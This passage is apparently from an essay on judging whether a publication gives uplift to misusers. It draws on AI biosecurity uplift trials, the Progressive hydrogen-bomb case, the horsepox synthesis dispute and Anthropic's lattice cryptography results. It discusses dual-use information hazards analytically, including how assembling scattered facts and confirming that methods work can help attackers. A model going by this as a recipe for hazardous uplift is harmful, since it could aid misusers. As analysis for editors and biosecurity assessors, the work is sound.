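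AI helps beginners far more with work they can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biosecurity. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that experts had taken.

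Several of the models were the same as, or closely related to, those in the laboratory trial, so better models can't explain much of the gap. The two trials did measure different things, since this one scored answers and the laboratory trial tested whether people could complete an experiment. But the contrast fits the view that AI conveys explicit knowledge much better than practical skill. It also suggests that laboratory results are a poor guide to fields such as cryptography, where an attacker does most of the work at a computer.

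The models often scored higher on their own than the novices using them. The novices must therefore have ignored good answers or failed to ask for them. As people get better at using AI, the uplift could grow even if the models stay the same.

Some trials grade written plans, a test that falls between a quiz and an experiment. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* reports an uplift of 2.53-fold for Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold for the smaller Sonnet 4. With so few people in each group, one or two unusually good planners could change these ratios considerably. Because nobody tries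 to carry out the plans, a high grade shows only that a plan looks right to the graders.

Laboratory trials are slow and expensive by comparison, and we may learn very little from a small one. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot that compared people using OpenAI's o1 model and the internet with people using the internet alone. The pilot was too small to give significant results, but the researchers thought it was useful to watch how people worked with the AI.

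### Expert ratings in system cards

AI companies publish a report called a system card when they release a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic found that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from the earlier Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that limited that model's ability to replace scarce experts. The judgement on Opus 5.5 therefore rests partly on tests of Mythos 5.1.

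For those tests, Anthropic asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. A score of 0 meant "No useful information beyond textbooks/simple web search", which is close to what authors claim when they say a paper adds nothing. A 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and a 4 meant it matched a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, but a third gave it a 0.

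If chemists disagree this much about whether the same model offers anything beyond a textbook, a journal shouldn't rely on one referee's opinion that a manuscript doesn't. The ratings also lack a control group, so each specialist had to imagine what they could have done without the model, which a trial would measure.

Anthropic also ran an exercise in which five biologists with doctorates each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours on a beneficial task, protecting a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease. Their teams scored slightly higher than the other three, but the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs, and the best team without a plant disease expert beat one of the experts' teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model, but no team tried it that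 way, and five teams are too few for a precise estimate.

Mythos 5.1 also scored 0.58 on a difficult virology test on which human experts averaged 0.221. But experts who worked with it found that it made large errors in scale, guessed at some figures, and reassured them about practical obstacles until they challenged it. People who knew enough to question its advice caught more of these mistakes, while others carried them into their plans. A model can therefore score high on a test and still give a beginner only limited help, as in the laboratory trial.

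People with training may gain much more. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups, according to a copy of the system card for *Claude Fable 5*. In September the company said it had blocked users whose work with Claude could have supported the development of biological weapons. The CBS News headline, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, identified them as scientists. Trials with novices provide little evidence about people like these, who may already have the practical skill and need only the information.

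### From an assistant to a paper

None of these trials measured the effect of publishing a paper. In the laboratory trial, both groups could read the same scientific literature, so the difference between their results shows what an AI assistant added to it. The researchers would have needed a third group without access to the literature to learn what the literature added.

If an assistant gives little help, a paper that only repeats or summarises known results probably gives even less, because it can't answer questions, explain a term in simpler words or suggest what went wrong. The same inference fails for a paper that contains something new. The novices were using established techniques, and an assistant that can only explain what is already known can't supply a missing discovery. A paper that reports the discovery could help a skilled reader more than months of good advice.

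Papers can also be more reliable than an AI assistant. The AI models in the laboratory trial gave confident advice that was often wrong, and novices had little way to tell when it was. A published method has at least worked for its authors, and perhaps for others who repeated it.

A company may be able to restrict or withdraw its assistant, but authors can't take back a published paper. A small uplift from a paper may therefore be available to every reader for decades, including future readers with better tools than anyone has now.

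Many people will use published papers and AI models together. Someone who can't follow a paper can ask a model to explain it, and a model that can search the web may find the paper for them. This is another reason for an assessor to include AI in the baseline.

### A trial of publication

Researchers could test the effect of publication directly by using a harmless result that nobody has published. They might pay a specialist to find a flaw in a lock built for the experiment and write it up as a normal paper. They would then randomly assign volunteers to three groups, all of which would have internet access and try to open the lock. The first group would not have the paper. The second would have it somewhere in a large online library but would not be told it was there. The third would receive the paper and be told it was relevant.

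Suppose that 6% of the first group open the lock, 8% of the second and 15% of the third. Giving people the paper raises the success rate by nine percentage points, but publishing it raises the rate by only two, because most people in the second group never find it or don't see its importance. Interviews with the first group would show how many worked out the flaw themselves, which estimates *d*. Giving half of each group an AI model would show whether AI makes the paper more useful, by explaining it, or less useful, by finding the flaw without it.

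The volunteers should resemble the misusers the assessor is worried about. For a laboratory technique, that would probably mean running separate trials with novices and trained people.

The main difficulty is recruiting enough volunteers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 5% to 10%, at the usual level of significance, researchers would need about 430 people in each group. Each group would be nearly three times the size of Hong and colleagues' entire trial. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take about 2,300 people per group, and a rise from 1% to 1.1% about 163,000. No laboratory could run a trial that large, yet an increase of a tenth of a percentage point could matter if the harm were terrible enough.

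A trial can therefore detect a large uplift or make one unlikely, but it can't show that there is none. Researchers can learn more from a small trial by recording how far each person gets and how long each step takes, as Hong and colleagues did, because partial progress shows up even when hardly anyone finishes. They then have to judge how much partial progress would help a real misuser, who gains nothing unless he eventually completes every step.

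The results of such a trial could be dual-use too, because a misuser who reads that beginners succeed with one source and fail with another learns which to choose. Hong and colleagues' advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security assessed the ethical risks of publishing their study before authorising it.

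## How publication can help even when the content is known

People often have only part of a result, but the uplift formula treats them as either having it or lacking it. A burglar may own a textbook that describes the weakness in a hotel's key cards and a trade magazine that names the cards' maker, and still not know how to open a door. A paper could help him without adding anything to the science. It might put the facts together, explain them in words he can follow, show that the trick works on a real lock, or give him the idea of targeting hotels. An editor who traces every fact in the paper to an earlier source could still miss these kinds of help.

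### Putting scattered facts together

Collecting published answers in one place saves a reader some searching, but identifying the correct ones can save much more work. Suppose a device involves ten design choices, and the literature contains two plausible answers to each. That makes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, of which only one works. Someone who can test each choice separately needs at most ten tests, but someone who can test only the finished device should expect to build about 512 of them. A paper that lists the ten correct answers saves the second person nearly all of that work.

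A clear explanation of known results also lets people with less training use them. Specialists write for each other and leave out what their readers already know, so an outsider may have the right paper and get nothing from it.

One objection is that anyone able to build a dangerous device can also read and sort the literature about it. An American judge considered this objection in 1979, in a case about the hydrogen bomb.

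### The case against The Progressive

*The Progressive*, a political monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, for an article on nuclear secrecy. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) reports that Morland had taken only a few undergraduate science courses. He spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials, then wrote an account of how a hydrogen bomb works. He said he had used only public sources. In March 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine from printing the article.

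The magazine argued that any diligent person could find the same information. The government replied that some of it had never appeared in print, and that even public facts could become dangerous when combined. On 26 March the judge, Robert Warren, temporarily barred publication of the technical portions.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Judge Warren found that Morland's article on the hydrogen bomb contained concepts vital to the weapon that were not in the public literature. He wrote that public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type that the United States used. Morland had therefore helped his readers choose among the designs. Warren thought this took enough expertise to ask the right questions and to tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones.

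He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". In his example, French physicists working on nuclear chain reactions in the late 1930s overlooked a point that later seemed elementary, and no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year. This is a good answer to the claim that capable people need no help, because these physicists were among the most capable in the field.

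Warren also argued that the information could not be easy to get, since only five countries had the hydrogen bomb about 26 years after the first American test. This is weaker evidence, because other countries may not have tried to build one. DeVolpi and colleagues point out that most small countries would have no military use for a hydrogen bomb, since ordinary atomic bombs are destructive enough.

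Four employees of Argonne, a government laboratory that does not design weapons, reviewed Morland's draft for the magazine and later wrote *Born Secret*. They found a couple of ideas in the draft that had not occurred to them, although they had never tried to work out how a hydrogen bomb functions. They thought a competent physicist who tried would probably reach the same ideas, and a well-qualified team certainly would. The draft also contained serious errors and no quantities, and anyone starting from it would still need a development programme costing billions of dollars. Most of the four concluded that publishing it would do no harm.

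They may have been right about a well-qualified team, but Warren was worried about how soon it would get there.

Warren sided with the government mainly because of what he called the disparity of risk: a court can later correct a mistaken ruling against a magazine, but nobody can correct a nuclear war. This argument depends on how bad the harm would be, not on how much the article would contribute to it, so it could justify suppressing almost anything technical about hydrogen bombs. He had a stronger argument when he doubted that the public needed the technical details to debate secrecy. The Argonne reviewers had told the magazine much the same thing.

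### Reports on an open shelf

The case became harder for the government when a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a secret report on weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had mistakenly declassified two such reports. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three concepts that the government called the essential secret of the bomb.

Warren still refused to lift the injunction. His second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), issued in June, relied on an earlier appeals court ruling that classified information enters the public domain only through official disclosure. He held that declassifying a report by mistake did not count. For uplift, though, the reports' legal status matters much less than whether a foreign scientist or agent had read them, and Warren said he could not tell.

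The magazine also pointed to recent newspaper and magazine articles that touched on the same concepts, but Warren found the articles vague and speculative. He contrasted specifying the three necessary concepts with "merely mentioning numerous concepts that may or may not be important". A reader of those articles would still have had to work out which concepts were necessary.

Charles Hansen, a computer programmer and hobbyist in California who had not seen Morland's article, worked out his own design from public information and described it in a letter to a senator. A Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September. The government then withdrew its case, saying that the letter had revealed the secret. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, dismissed the appeal on 1 October. *The Progressive*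 published Morland's article in November, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*.

No higher court decided whether a private writer can create a secret by combining public facts. Hansen's letter is decent evidence that a determined amateur could work out a lot from public sources in 1979. It is weaker evidence of what he could have done a year earlier, because by the time he wrote it, the lawsuit had produced months of publicity and some useful hints.

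### Classifying a collection of unclassified facts

The government's argument about combining public facts resembles a rule that it applies to its own documents. The rule, *Compilation* (2013) in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets officials classify a collection of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that deserves secrecy and that they do not reveal separately. For example, a list of guards' shifts and a list of delivery times may each be harmless, but together they may show when a gate is open and unguarded. The regulation applies an executive order that still defines US classification rules, according to *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) by ISOO, the office that oversees the system.

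In 2008 the US Navy told its classifiers to consider the rule when updating their guides, because so much of its data was on unclassified networks. The Federation of American Scientists, which reported the instruction, warned that the policy "lends itself to misuse" because it is even more subjective than ordinary classification.

Arvin Quist thought officials far too often used the rule that lets them classify a list of unclassified items. In *Classification of Compilations of Information*, he argues that an adversary who can get every item on a list can also make the list. Classifying it then costs money and makes the whole classification system less credible. In his view, if a list does reveal a secret, officials should already have classified at least one of the items.

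He also cites a hypothetical case in which the location of one missile silo is unclassified but a list of all 500 is secret. Nobody could say whether a list of 23 or 499 would be secret. Courts have found such cases difficult too. When a reporter asked for the readiness ratings of the Army's 168 major combat units, a trial judge ordered the ratings released, partly because different people could have requested them one at a time. An appeals court reversed the decision in 1982.

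Quist makes an exception for collections to which an expert has added something, such as a selection of the reliable figures or comments on their accuracy. The expert's judgement is itself information, which officials can classify if it deserves secrecy. Morland's article was much more than a list by this test.

Journal editors can use this distinction, but they can't use Quist's remedy. A government that spots the danger early can withhold one item to keep the collection incomplete. By the time an editor receives a review article, every item is already in print, so the editor can only decide whether to publish the collection.

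Quist considered another exception, for lists that take a lot of work to compile, but rejected it, partly because copyright and trade secret law mostly don't protect effort alone. That may be a sensible way to decide who owns a list, but publishing the list still saves time for a misuser who would have spent six months compiling it.

### What assembly adds when AI can do it

An AI model with web access can now collect and summarise a hundred papers in minutes. For anyone with a model that won't refuse the task, a plain list of public facts is therefore much less useful than it was when Quist wrote.

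Choosing correctly between conflicting facts is harder, as the models' bad advice in the 2025 laboratory trial showed. Small differences in accuracy also matter a lot. In the earlier example of ten design choices, a model that gets each choice right 90% of the time, independently of the others, gets all ten right only about 35% of the time. At 99% per choice, that rises to about 90%. The value of a published answer could therefore fall quite suddenly as models improve.

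Even when the content is known, a published account would have some advantages for a misuser. A model may refuse to put together a dangerous set of facts, but anyone can read them on a web page. Publication could also weaken developers' incentive to make their models refuse, because the same answer may then fall under California's exclusion for public information.

An editor can get some idea of how much a manuscript adds by bringing known results together if a specialist asks widely available models the question it answers, without showing them the manuscript. If the models repeatedly give the manuscript's answer, publishing it would probably save readers little work in choosing an answer. If the models give several different answers, readers could learn from the manuscript which one to believe. The specialist will ask better questions than most misusers would, so the test may understate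 how much the manuscript would help them.

### Confirming that something works

People can read a complete description of a method and still doubt that it works. Reporting that it does can save them failed experiments, as in the mousepox case, and can also persuade them to try in the first place. Suppose an attempt would cost a criminal group $2 million and bring in $5 million if it succeeded. If the group thinks the method has a 30% chance of working, the attempt would bring in $1.5 million on average, less than it costs, so the group doesn't try. If a paper then convinces the group that the method works and that they could repeat it, the attempt looks profitable.

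Confirmation also affects how long people persist. Suppose the group tries anyway, and each attempt has a one-in-five chance of success if the method works. After five failures, the group should think there is only about a 12% chance that the method works, and may well give up. If it knows somebody else has succeeded, it will blame its own technique and try again.

In the *Progressive* case, the government supplied the confirmation. DeVolpi and three colleagues could not tell how closely Morland's diagrams matched real warheads, and they thought the material had essentially no value to another country without official verification. Then the government stated in public affidavits that Morland's description was essentially correct, though incomplete. They complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn. The Department of Energy classified the letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley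 printed it anyway.

The magazine had asked the department to verify the article's accuracy before the lawsuit. The department's policy was not to comment on such material, but it could hardly ask a court to suppress the article without explaining what was dangerous about it.

Hansen had found a way to exploit this problem. As a hobby, he ran a contest in which people designed hydrogen bombs from public information. He submitted the entries to the department for clearance, and the winner would be the first person whose design it classified. If the department had cleared the bad designs and classified the good ones, its decisions would have revealed which designs were good.

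### The horsepox dispute

In January 2018 *PLOS ONE* published a paper by Ryan Noyce, David Evans and a colleague, who had built the horsepox virus in a laboratory. Horsepox is a close relative of smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before vaccination eradicated it. Only two laboratories are known to hold smallpox today, and hardly anyone is still immune. Critics feared the paper would help someone recreate smallpox.

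The journal had asked a committee of editors and outside experts to review the paper. The committee found that it "did not provide new information specifically enabling the creation of a smallpox virus", according to Pandora Report's *The Synthesis of Horsepox Virus and the Failure of Dual-Use Research Oversight*. It said the authors had used methods, materials and knowledge that researchers had already applied to other viruses. It also agreed unanimously that the benefits, especially for vaccines, outweighed the risks. "We haven't described anything that isn't well-known in the field," Evans said in CIDRAP's *Step-by-step horsepox study stokes dual-use controversy*.

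In a later defence, *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research*, Noyce and Evans (2018) wrote that the world is full of talented scientists who do not need a blueprint. They added that the work was still difficult and took advanced training, insider knowledge and facilities that few people have. These points address experts who could do the work without the paper and novices who could not do it even with the paper, but not a trained team that has considered such a project and decided it would probably fail.

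That team would learn something from the paper even if it already knew every method in it. Noyce and Evans called horsepox the largest virus anyone had yet assembled, and said their work showed that synthetic biology could probably produce any virus. If they were right about its size, the methods may have been known, but nobody had shown that they would work on a virus this large.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence specialist at George Mason University, criticised the committee's finding on these grounds in the Pandora Report. He wrote that the researchers had found new solutions to several problems along the way. He also objected to the word "specifically", because Evans himself had told the World Health Organization that the work was a stark demonstration that the same was possible with smallpox.

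In *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, Inglesby (2018) argued that the horsepox paper reduced the uncertainties facing anyone who wanted to make smallpox. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the WHO on smallpox research: "There are things in this paper that I wouldn't know how to do". Coming from an expert, this counts heavily against the claim that everything in the paper was well known. Inglesby acknowledged that some virologists saw no major technical advance. Even if they were right, he thought it unwise to bring the full details together in one published manuscript.

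He also rejected the idea that showing the work was possible was a benefit in itself, because that reasoning could justify creating almost any new danger. A demonstration can be valuable when the people who need to prepare for a danger don't believe in it. But Noyce and Evans themselves noted that the WHO had already discussed this danger, so at least some of the people it was most important to convince were already taking it seriously.

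Noyce and Evans's best argument was that attempts to oppose technology have failed for centuries, and that governments should control its dangerous products instead. Canada, for example, makes it a crime to possess smallpox virus. Such laws may well prevent more misuse than editors can. They don't affect whether a paper gives a misuser confidence, but a misuser who expects to be caught may not act on that confidence.

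### Hiroshima as the main disclosure

Henry Smyth's 1962 article *Publication of the "Smyth Report"* called Hiroshima the great disclosure. Smyth argued that published information and spying had probably mattered little to other countries' weapons programmes compared with the basic principles and the certainty of success. He noted that the United States had never officially released any information on the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union soon had one.

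Smyth was defending his own report, and he admitted that nobody could really estimate how much other countries had gained from it. He also said that some of the facts he had left out were enormously valuable to people trying to build a bomb. His view therefore supports publishing an outline once everyone knows something works, but not the details.

Similarly, *Science* reported the horsepox team's success in July 2017, six months before the paper appeared. A misuser who wanted to know whether such work was possible already had the answer, so *PLOS ONE* was mostly deciding whether to release the details. The researchers, by contrast, could have kept their success quiet before they announced it, an option the American government did not have with Hiroshima. Inglesby thought the right time for oversight was before an experiment started or received funding, because by publication many people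 have already seen the work and only one journal has to agree to print it.

### How a warning draws attention

Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, agreed with Evans that the possibility of making a large poxvirus was hardly a secret among synthetic biologists, since scientists had already assembled much larger genomes. But he thought most other people would not have connected that work with dangerous viruses until news reports about horsepox made the connection explicit. For Esvelt, then, the affair was an information hazard even if specialists learned nothing from the paper.

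Critics of a dangerous paper can add to this problem. Koblentz wrote a public blog post listing the obstacles the authors had overcome, to show that the journal's committee was wrong. A misuser who would never have finished reading the paper could learn from the post which parts were important.

Esvelt tried to avoid doing the same. When he complained that some public websites conveniently summarise dangerous information, he deliberately gave no references, so readers could not check the claim. He argued that each citation of a public hazard seems almost harmless, but that together they make dangerous details easy for everyone to find.

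One of the Argonne reviewers, George Stanford, had raised a similar worry, that Morland's article might take some of the mystique out of hydrogen bombs and prompt research that nobody would otherwise have begun. Sam Day, the magazine's managing editor, disagreed. He thought the mystique did not deter governments with the industry and the desire to build such bombs, and mainly kept the public from debating them.

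Day's argument works for hydrogen bombs and smallpox, because every government already knew about them, but it is a poor argument for publishing something few people have thought of. A more original warning is more likely to give someone an idea for misuse, though it may also be more useful to people who can do something about the danger. Esvelt, for example, used the horsepox controversy to argue for better screening of synthetic DNA orders.

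Trying to suppress a publication can attract more attention than printing it. Without the lawsuit, Morland's article would have gone to the readers of a small magazine. The lawsuit made it national news, and by September the *Chicago Tribune* was telling the government it planned to print parts of Hansen's letter.

### How silence draws attention

In 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across some recent foreign scientific journals. He saw that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, according to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*. He concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on a weapon, and he wrote to Stalin to urge that the Soviet Union resume its own research.

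Most readers would have noticed nothing, but Flyorov had helped discover a new form of nuclear fission in 1940, so he knew what should have been in those journals.

Flyorov's letter may have had less influence than the story suggests. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of the British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, and that these reports made the Kremlin more interested in its nuclear scientists. Flyorov's inference was correct, but his government had better evidence. A country without such intelligence might have had only the missing papers as evidence.

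The more papers people expect from a field, the more likely they are to notice when it stops publishing. If a field normally produces five papers a month and one laboratory withholds one of them, outsiders are unlikely to notice. But if every laboratory stops publishing for six months, thirty papers are missing, and anyone who follows the field will wonder why. This is a problem for the kind of field-wide rule that Shevlane and Dafoe favour, because the rule becomes more conspicuous as more laboratories obey it, unless they keep publishing harmless work on the same subject.

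Silence at least reveals less than a paper would. Flyorov could infer from it that there was a weapons project, but not how the weapon worked. Knowing that a project existed was still enough for him to ask for a Soviet one.

### Signs to look for in a manuscript

After tracing a manuscript's facts to earlier sources, an assessor can reread it for signs that it would help a misuser in other ways. Ordinary review articles show several of these signs, so finding one is a reason to look more closely, but not necessarily to reject the paper.

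- The authors say which of several conflicting published accounts is right, particularly if they have tested them.
- The references come from fields that rarely cite each other, or from sources that a newcomer would struggle to find. In that case the reference list may be useful even without the text.
- The manuscript is much easier to follow than its sources. Diagrams, worked examples and lists of common mistakes can all reduce the training a reader needs.
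- The authors report success with something that earlier papers only proposed, or they have inside knowledge that would make readers trust an existing guess.
- The authors tell the editor that the work is new and the safety reviewers that it is well known. Both can be true, but the authors should be able to say exactly what is new and why it would not help a misuser.
- The manuscript names a harmful use that readers don't need to know about to understand the science. Esvelt suggested that the horsepox team could have reported how well the virus worked as a vaccine without mentioning where it came from.
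- The title, abstract or press release puts the danger first, so that people who never read the paper will still hear about it.
- The authors have already described the work at a conference or to reporters. Some of the confirmation is then public, and a sudden withdrawal may attract the attention that the editor hoped to avoid.

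## When a theory may hold beyond the values already tested

Readers can use a new theory to calculate numbers that nobody has published, even if every number in the manuscript is already public. Authors sometimes defend publication on the ground that everything the theory has predicted so far matches measurements in the literature. An editor can check this by comparing each number with an earlier source, but the comparison covers only the predictions already made.

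Suppose nobody has yet learned to predict the tides, and a port publishes a table of last year's high tides. A smuggler who wants to bring a boat in next month can't do much with it. Then an oceanographer publishes a formula for calculating the tides from the positions of the sun and moon, and shows that it matches last year's table to within a few minutes. Every tide in her paper was already public, but the smuggler can now enter next month's dates and calculate when the water will be deep enough.

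The smuggler's best reason to trust the formula is that it matches the old table, though the oceanographer might cite the same match as a reason not to worry.

### Tables and rules

An editor can assess a table by applying the uplift formula to the values it contains, but to assess a rule she has to consider every value that a reader could calculate with it. A good rule makes thousands of values easier to derive at once. For last year's tides, *a* is close to 1. For next month's, *a* is zero because nobody has the values yet, and *d* is close to zero because a smuggler is unlikely to work out the formula himself.

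Some rules only summarise the data. A formula with five adjustable constants can fit five measurements exactly, even if they are random, and may then be badly wrong about the sixth. The editor therefore needs to know which data the authors used to build the rule. If the oceanographer set her constants using the tides from January to June, and the formula then correctly predicted the tides from July to December, those later tides were a real test. If she set the constants using the whole year, the match is weaker evidence.

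The more convincingly a paper shows that a theory is right, the more useful the theory's untested predictions become. Authors can still argue that those predictions would not help anyone cause harm, but they need to make that argument separately from the case for the theory.

### Inside and outside the tested range

The tested range is the set of values or conditions in which somebody has checked a theory against evidence. If the oceanographer checked her formula in calm weather at depths from two to six metres, a calm day with a depth of 4.3 metres is inside the range and a storm is outside it. Predictions inside the range are usually more reliable than predictions outside it, but they tend to give less uplift, because a reader could often estimate them from neighbouring values in the table. Predictions outside the range are harder to get any other way.

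A rule that fits every value tested so far can fail at the next one, as a puzzle from geometry shows. Straight lines joining every pair of points on a circle divide its inside into regions. With one, two, three, four and five points, the largest possible numbers of regions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Six points give at most 31 regions, rather than the 32 expected from doubling, and ten points give at most 256, rather than 512.

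A mathematical proof is a much safer guide to untested cases than a pattern, since a theorem holds in every case that meets its conditions. But those conditions may exclude the case that matters. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) described a method for solving a problem related to some modern encryption. Hu said that the analysis did not directly apply to ML-KEM, a US encryption standard, because ML-KEM relies on a version of the problem with extra structure that the proof does not cover. This limit on the proof does not show that the method would fail on ML-KEM.

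Cryptographers often test attacks on weakened versions of a system first. AES-128, a widely used cipher, scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers attack versions with fewer rounds to measure how much safety margin remains before an attack reaches the full cipher (The Hacker News, 2026). In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced a new attack on seven-round AES. According to *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026), it improved on the best known attack, which had stood since 2013.

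Even at seven rounds the attack is impractical, because it would require about 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker, all encrypted with the same key. The attack improved on earlier ones at seven rounds but did not reach an eighth. A result can therefore improve a lot within the tested range without extending that range.

### What to ask about a rule

An assessor who receives a paper containing a rule can ask four questions:

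1. Does the rule give values that nobody has published?
2. Are those values likely to be accurate?
3. Can a reader check them cheaply?
4. Do they bear on a harm?

If the answer to the first or last question is no, the rule's predictions add little to what a misuser could already do. Otherwise, they can help him if they are accurate enough to trust or easy enough to check. Suppose a rule is right one time in ten. He can expect to find a correct value after about ten hours if each check takes an hour, but he will probably give up if each takes a year.

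An incident in November 2026 shows how much a quick check can make up for poor accuracy. Anthropic had briefed several people, including the cryptocurrency executive Charles Hoskinson, on a forthcoming cryptography paper. He posted a hash of the paper's title so that he could later prove he had known it. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from a text. The same text always gives the same code, but it is impractical to work backwards from the code to the text.

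The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) writes in *Now It Can Be Told* that Michael DeBono used two AI models to guess plausible titles until he found the right one. The title was sixteen words long, and many guesses must have been wrong. But anyone could test a guess almost instantly by calculating its hash.

Whether a theory helps a misuser depends on whether it holds for the values he needs. For a smuggler who can land in only one harbour, a tide formula is useless if it fails there and may be all he needs if it works there, regardless of how well it works elsewhere.

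### An attack that is useless at today's sizes

These questions are harder to answer when a result is useless now but might become useful later. For example, in an invented encryption system with keys of size *n*, the old attack takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and a new one takes 2^(100 + *n*/20). The 100 is a fixed overhead at every key size, but the number of steps in the new attack grows much more slowly as keys get larger.

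The two attacks take the same number of steps when *n*/4 = 100 + *n*/20. Subtracting *n*/20 from both sides gives *n*/5 = 100, so *n* = 500. The table shows the number of steps on either side of that point, and what would happen if someone reduced the overhead from 100 to 20.

| Key size | Old attack | New attack, overhead 100 | New attack, overhead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *n* = 200 | 2⁵⁰ | 2¹¹⁰ | 2³⁰ |
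| *n* = 500 | 2¹²⁵ | 2¹²⁵ | 2⁴⁵ |
| *n* = 1,000 | 2²⁵⁰ | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2⁷⁰ |

Suppose everybody uses keys of size 200. The new attack then takes 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as many steps as the old one, so an editor could correctly say that nobody would use it. With the lower overhead, though, the new attack would be about a million times faster than the old one.

Reducing the overhead that far would be an enormous achievement, since it would mean using 2⁸⁰ times fewer steps for the same job. Smaller improvements might make no practical difference. Cutting the overhead from 100 to 60 would make the new attack about a trillion times faster, but at *n* = 200 it would still take 2⁷⁰ steps, compared with 2⁵⁰ for the old attack. At that size, the new attack becomes faster than the old one only when the overhead falls below 40. People watching the attack improve could therefore see years of progress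 that posed no danger, then have little warning before it became useful.

The paper's uplift depends on the chance that someone will get the overhead below 40 while people are still using keys of this size. If that chance is 2%, and nobody would have found the new approach without the paper, the paper gives about 2% as much uplift as a working attack would. That figure will rise if researchers start finding improvements.

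The same formula is useful to defenders, who often respond to a faster attack by using larger keys. Doubling *n* from 200 to 400 would increase the number of steps in the old attack from 2⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁰, but in the new attack with the lower overhead only from 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰. A defender who knew about the new attack while it was still useless could begin looking for a different system instead of planning to double the keys.

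### Anthropic's lattice papers

A real case of this kind arose on 30 November 2026, when Anthropic published the paper whose title DeBono had guessed. It concerns post-quantum cryptography, which should protect data even from powerful quantum computers people may one day build. NIST, the US standards agency, has chosen several post-quantum systems, including ML-KEM for setting up encryption keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures.

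ML-KEM and ML-DSA both rely on lattices. *Will AI really defeat cryptography?* (Ben-Sasson, 2026) describes a lattice as thousands of points on graph paper, extended to hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The two systems use structured lattices, which have extra patterns that make the systems more efficient. Cryptographers have long worried that an attacker might exploit these patterns. Aaronson recalls asking in 2022 why NIST didn't accept larger keys in exchange for less structure, and never getting an answer that fully made sense to him.

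Anthropic's paper describes a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. The algorithm is "quasi-polynomial", which means that the computation it needs grows much more slowly than exponentially as the problem gets larger. For example, when *n* rises from 256 to 1,024, the exponential 2ⁿ rises from 2²⁵⁶ to 2¹⁰²⁴, while the quasi-polynomial *n* to the power log₂ *n* rises only from 2⁶⁴ to 2¹⁰⁰. These figures illustrate the two kinds of growth and leave out overheads, which are huge in Anthropic's algorithm.

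The result was new, so nobody could have defended publishing it on the grounds that it was already in textbooks. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic found it with unreleased Claude models. In *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’* (Constantin, 2026), a cryptographer called it "very significant". But Anthropic, as quoted by Ben-Sasson, said that the work "does not have practical, real-world consequences for today's security systems", which amounts to claiming that *g* in the uplift formula is close to zero. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the weaknesses they reported privately to the government are unrelated to these papers.

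Anthropic also said it had tried to go further. According to Otto, the company concluded after its own tests that the method would not lead to a practical attack. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that the paper calls the attacks impractical at the sizes ML-KEM and ML-DSA use.

### The outside review

Two weeks before publication, Anthropic had shared the results with several members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 academic and industry cryptographers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) agreed that the attack was of no use at present. Against the two standards, it needs vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are themselves far from practical.

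The panel used AI models to help optimise the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. The panel found that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the standards.

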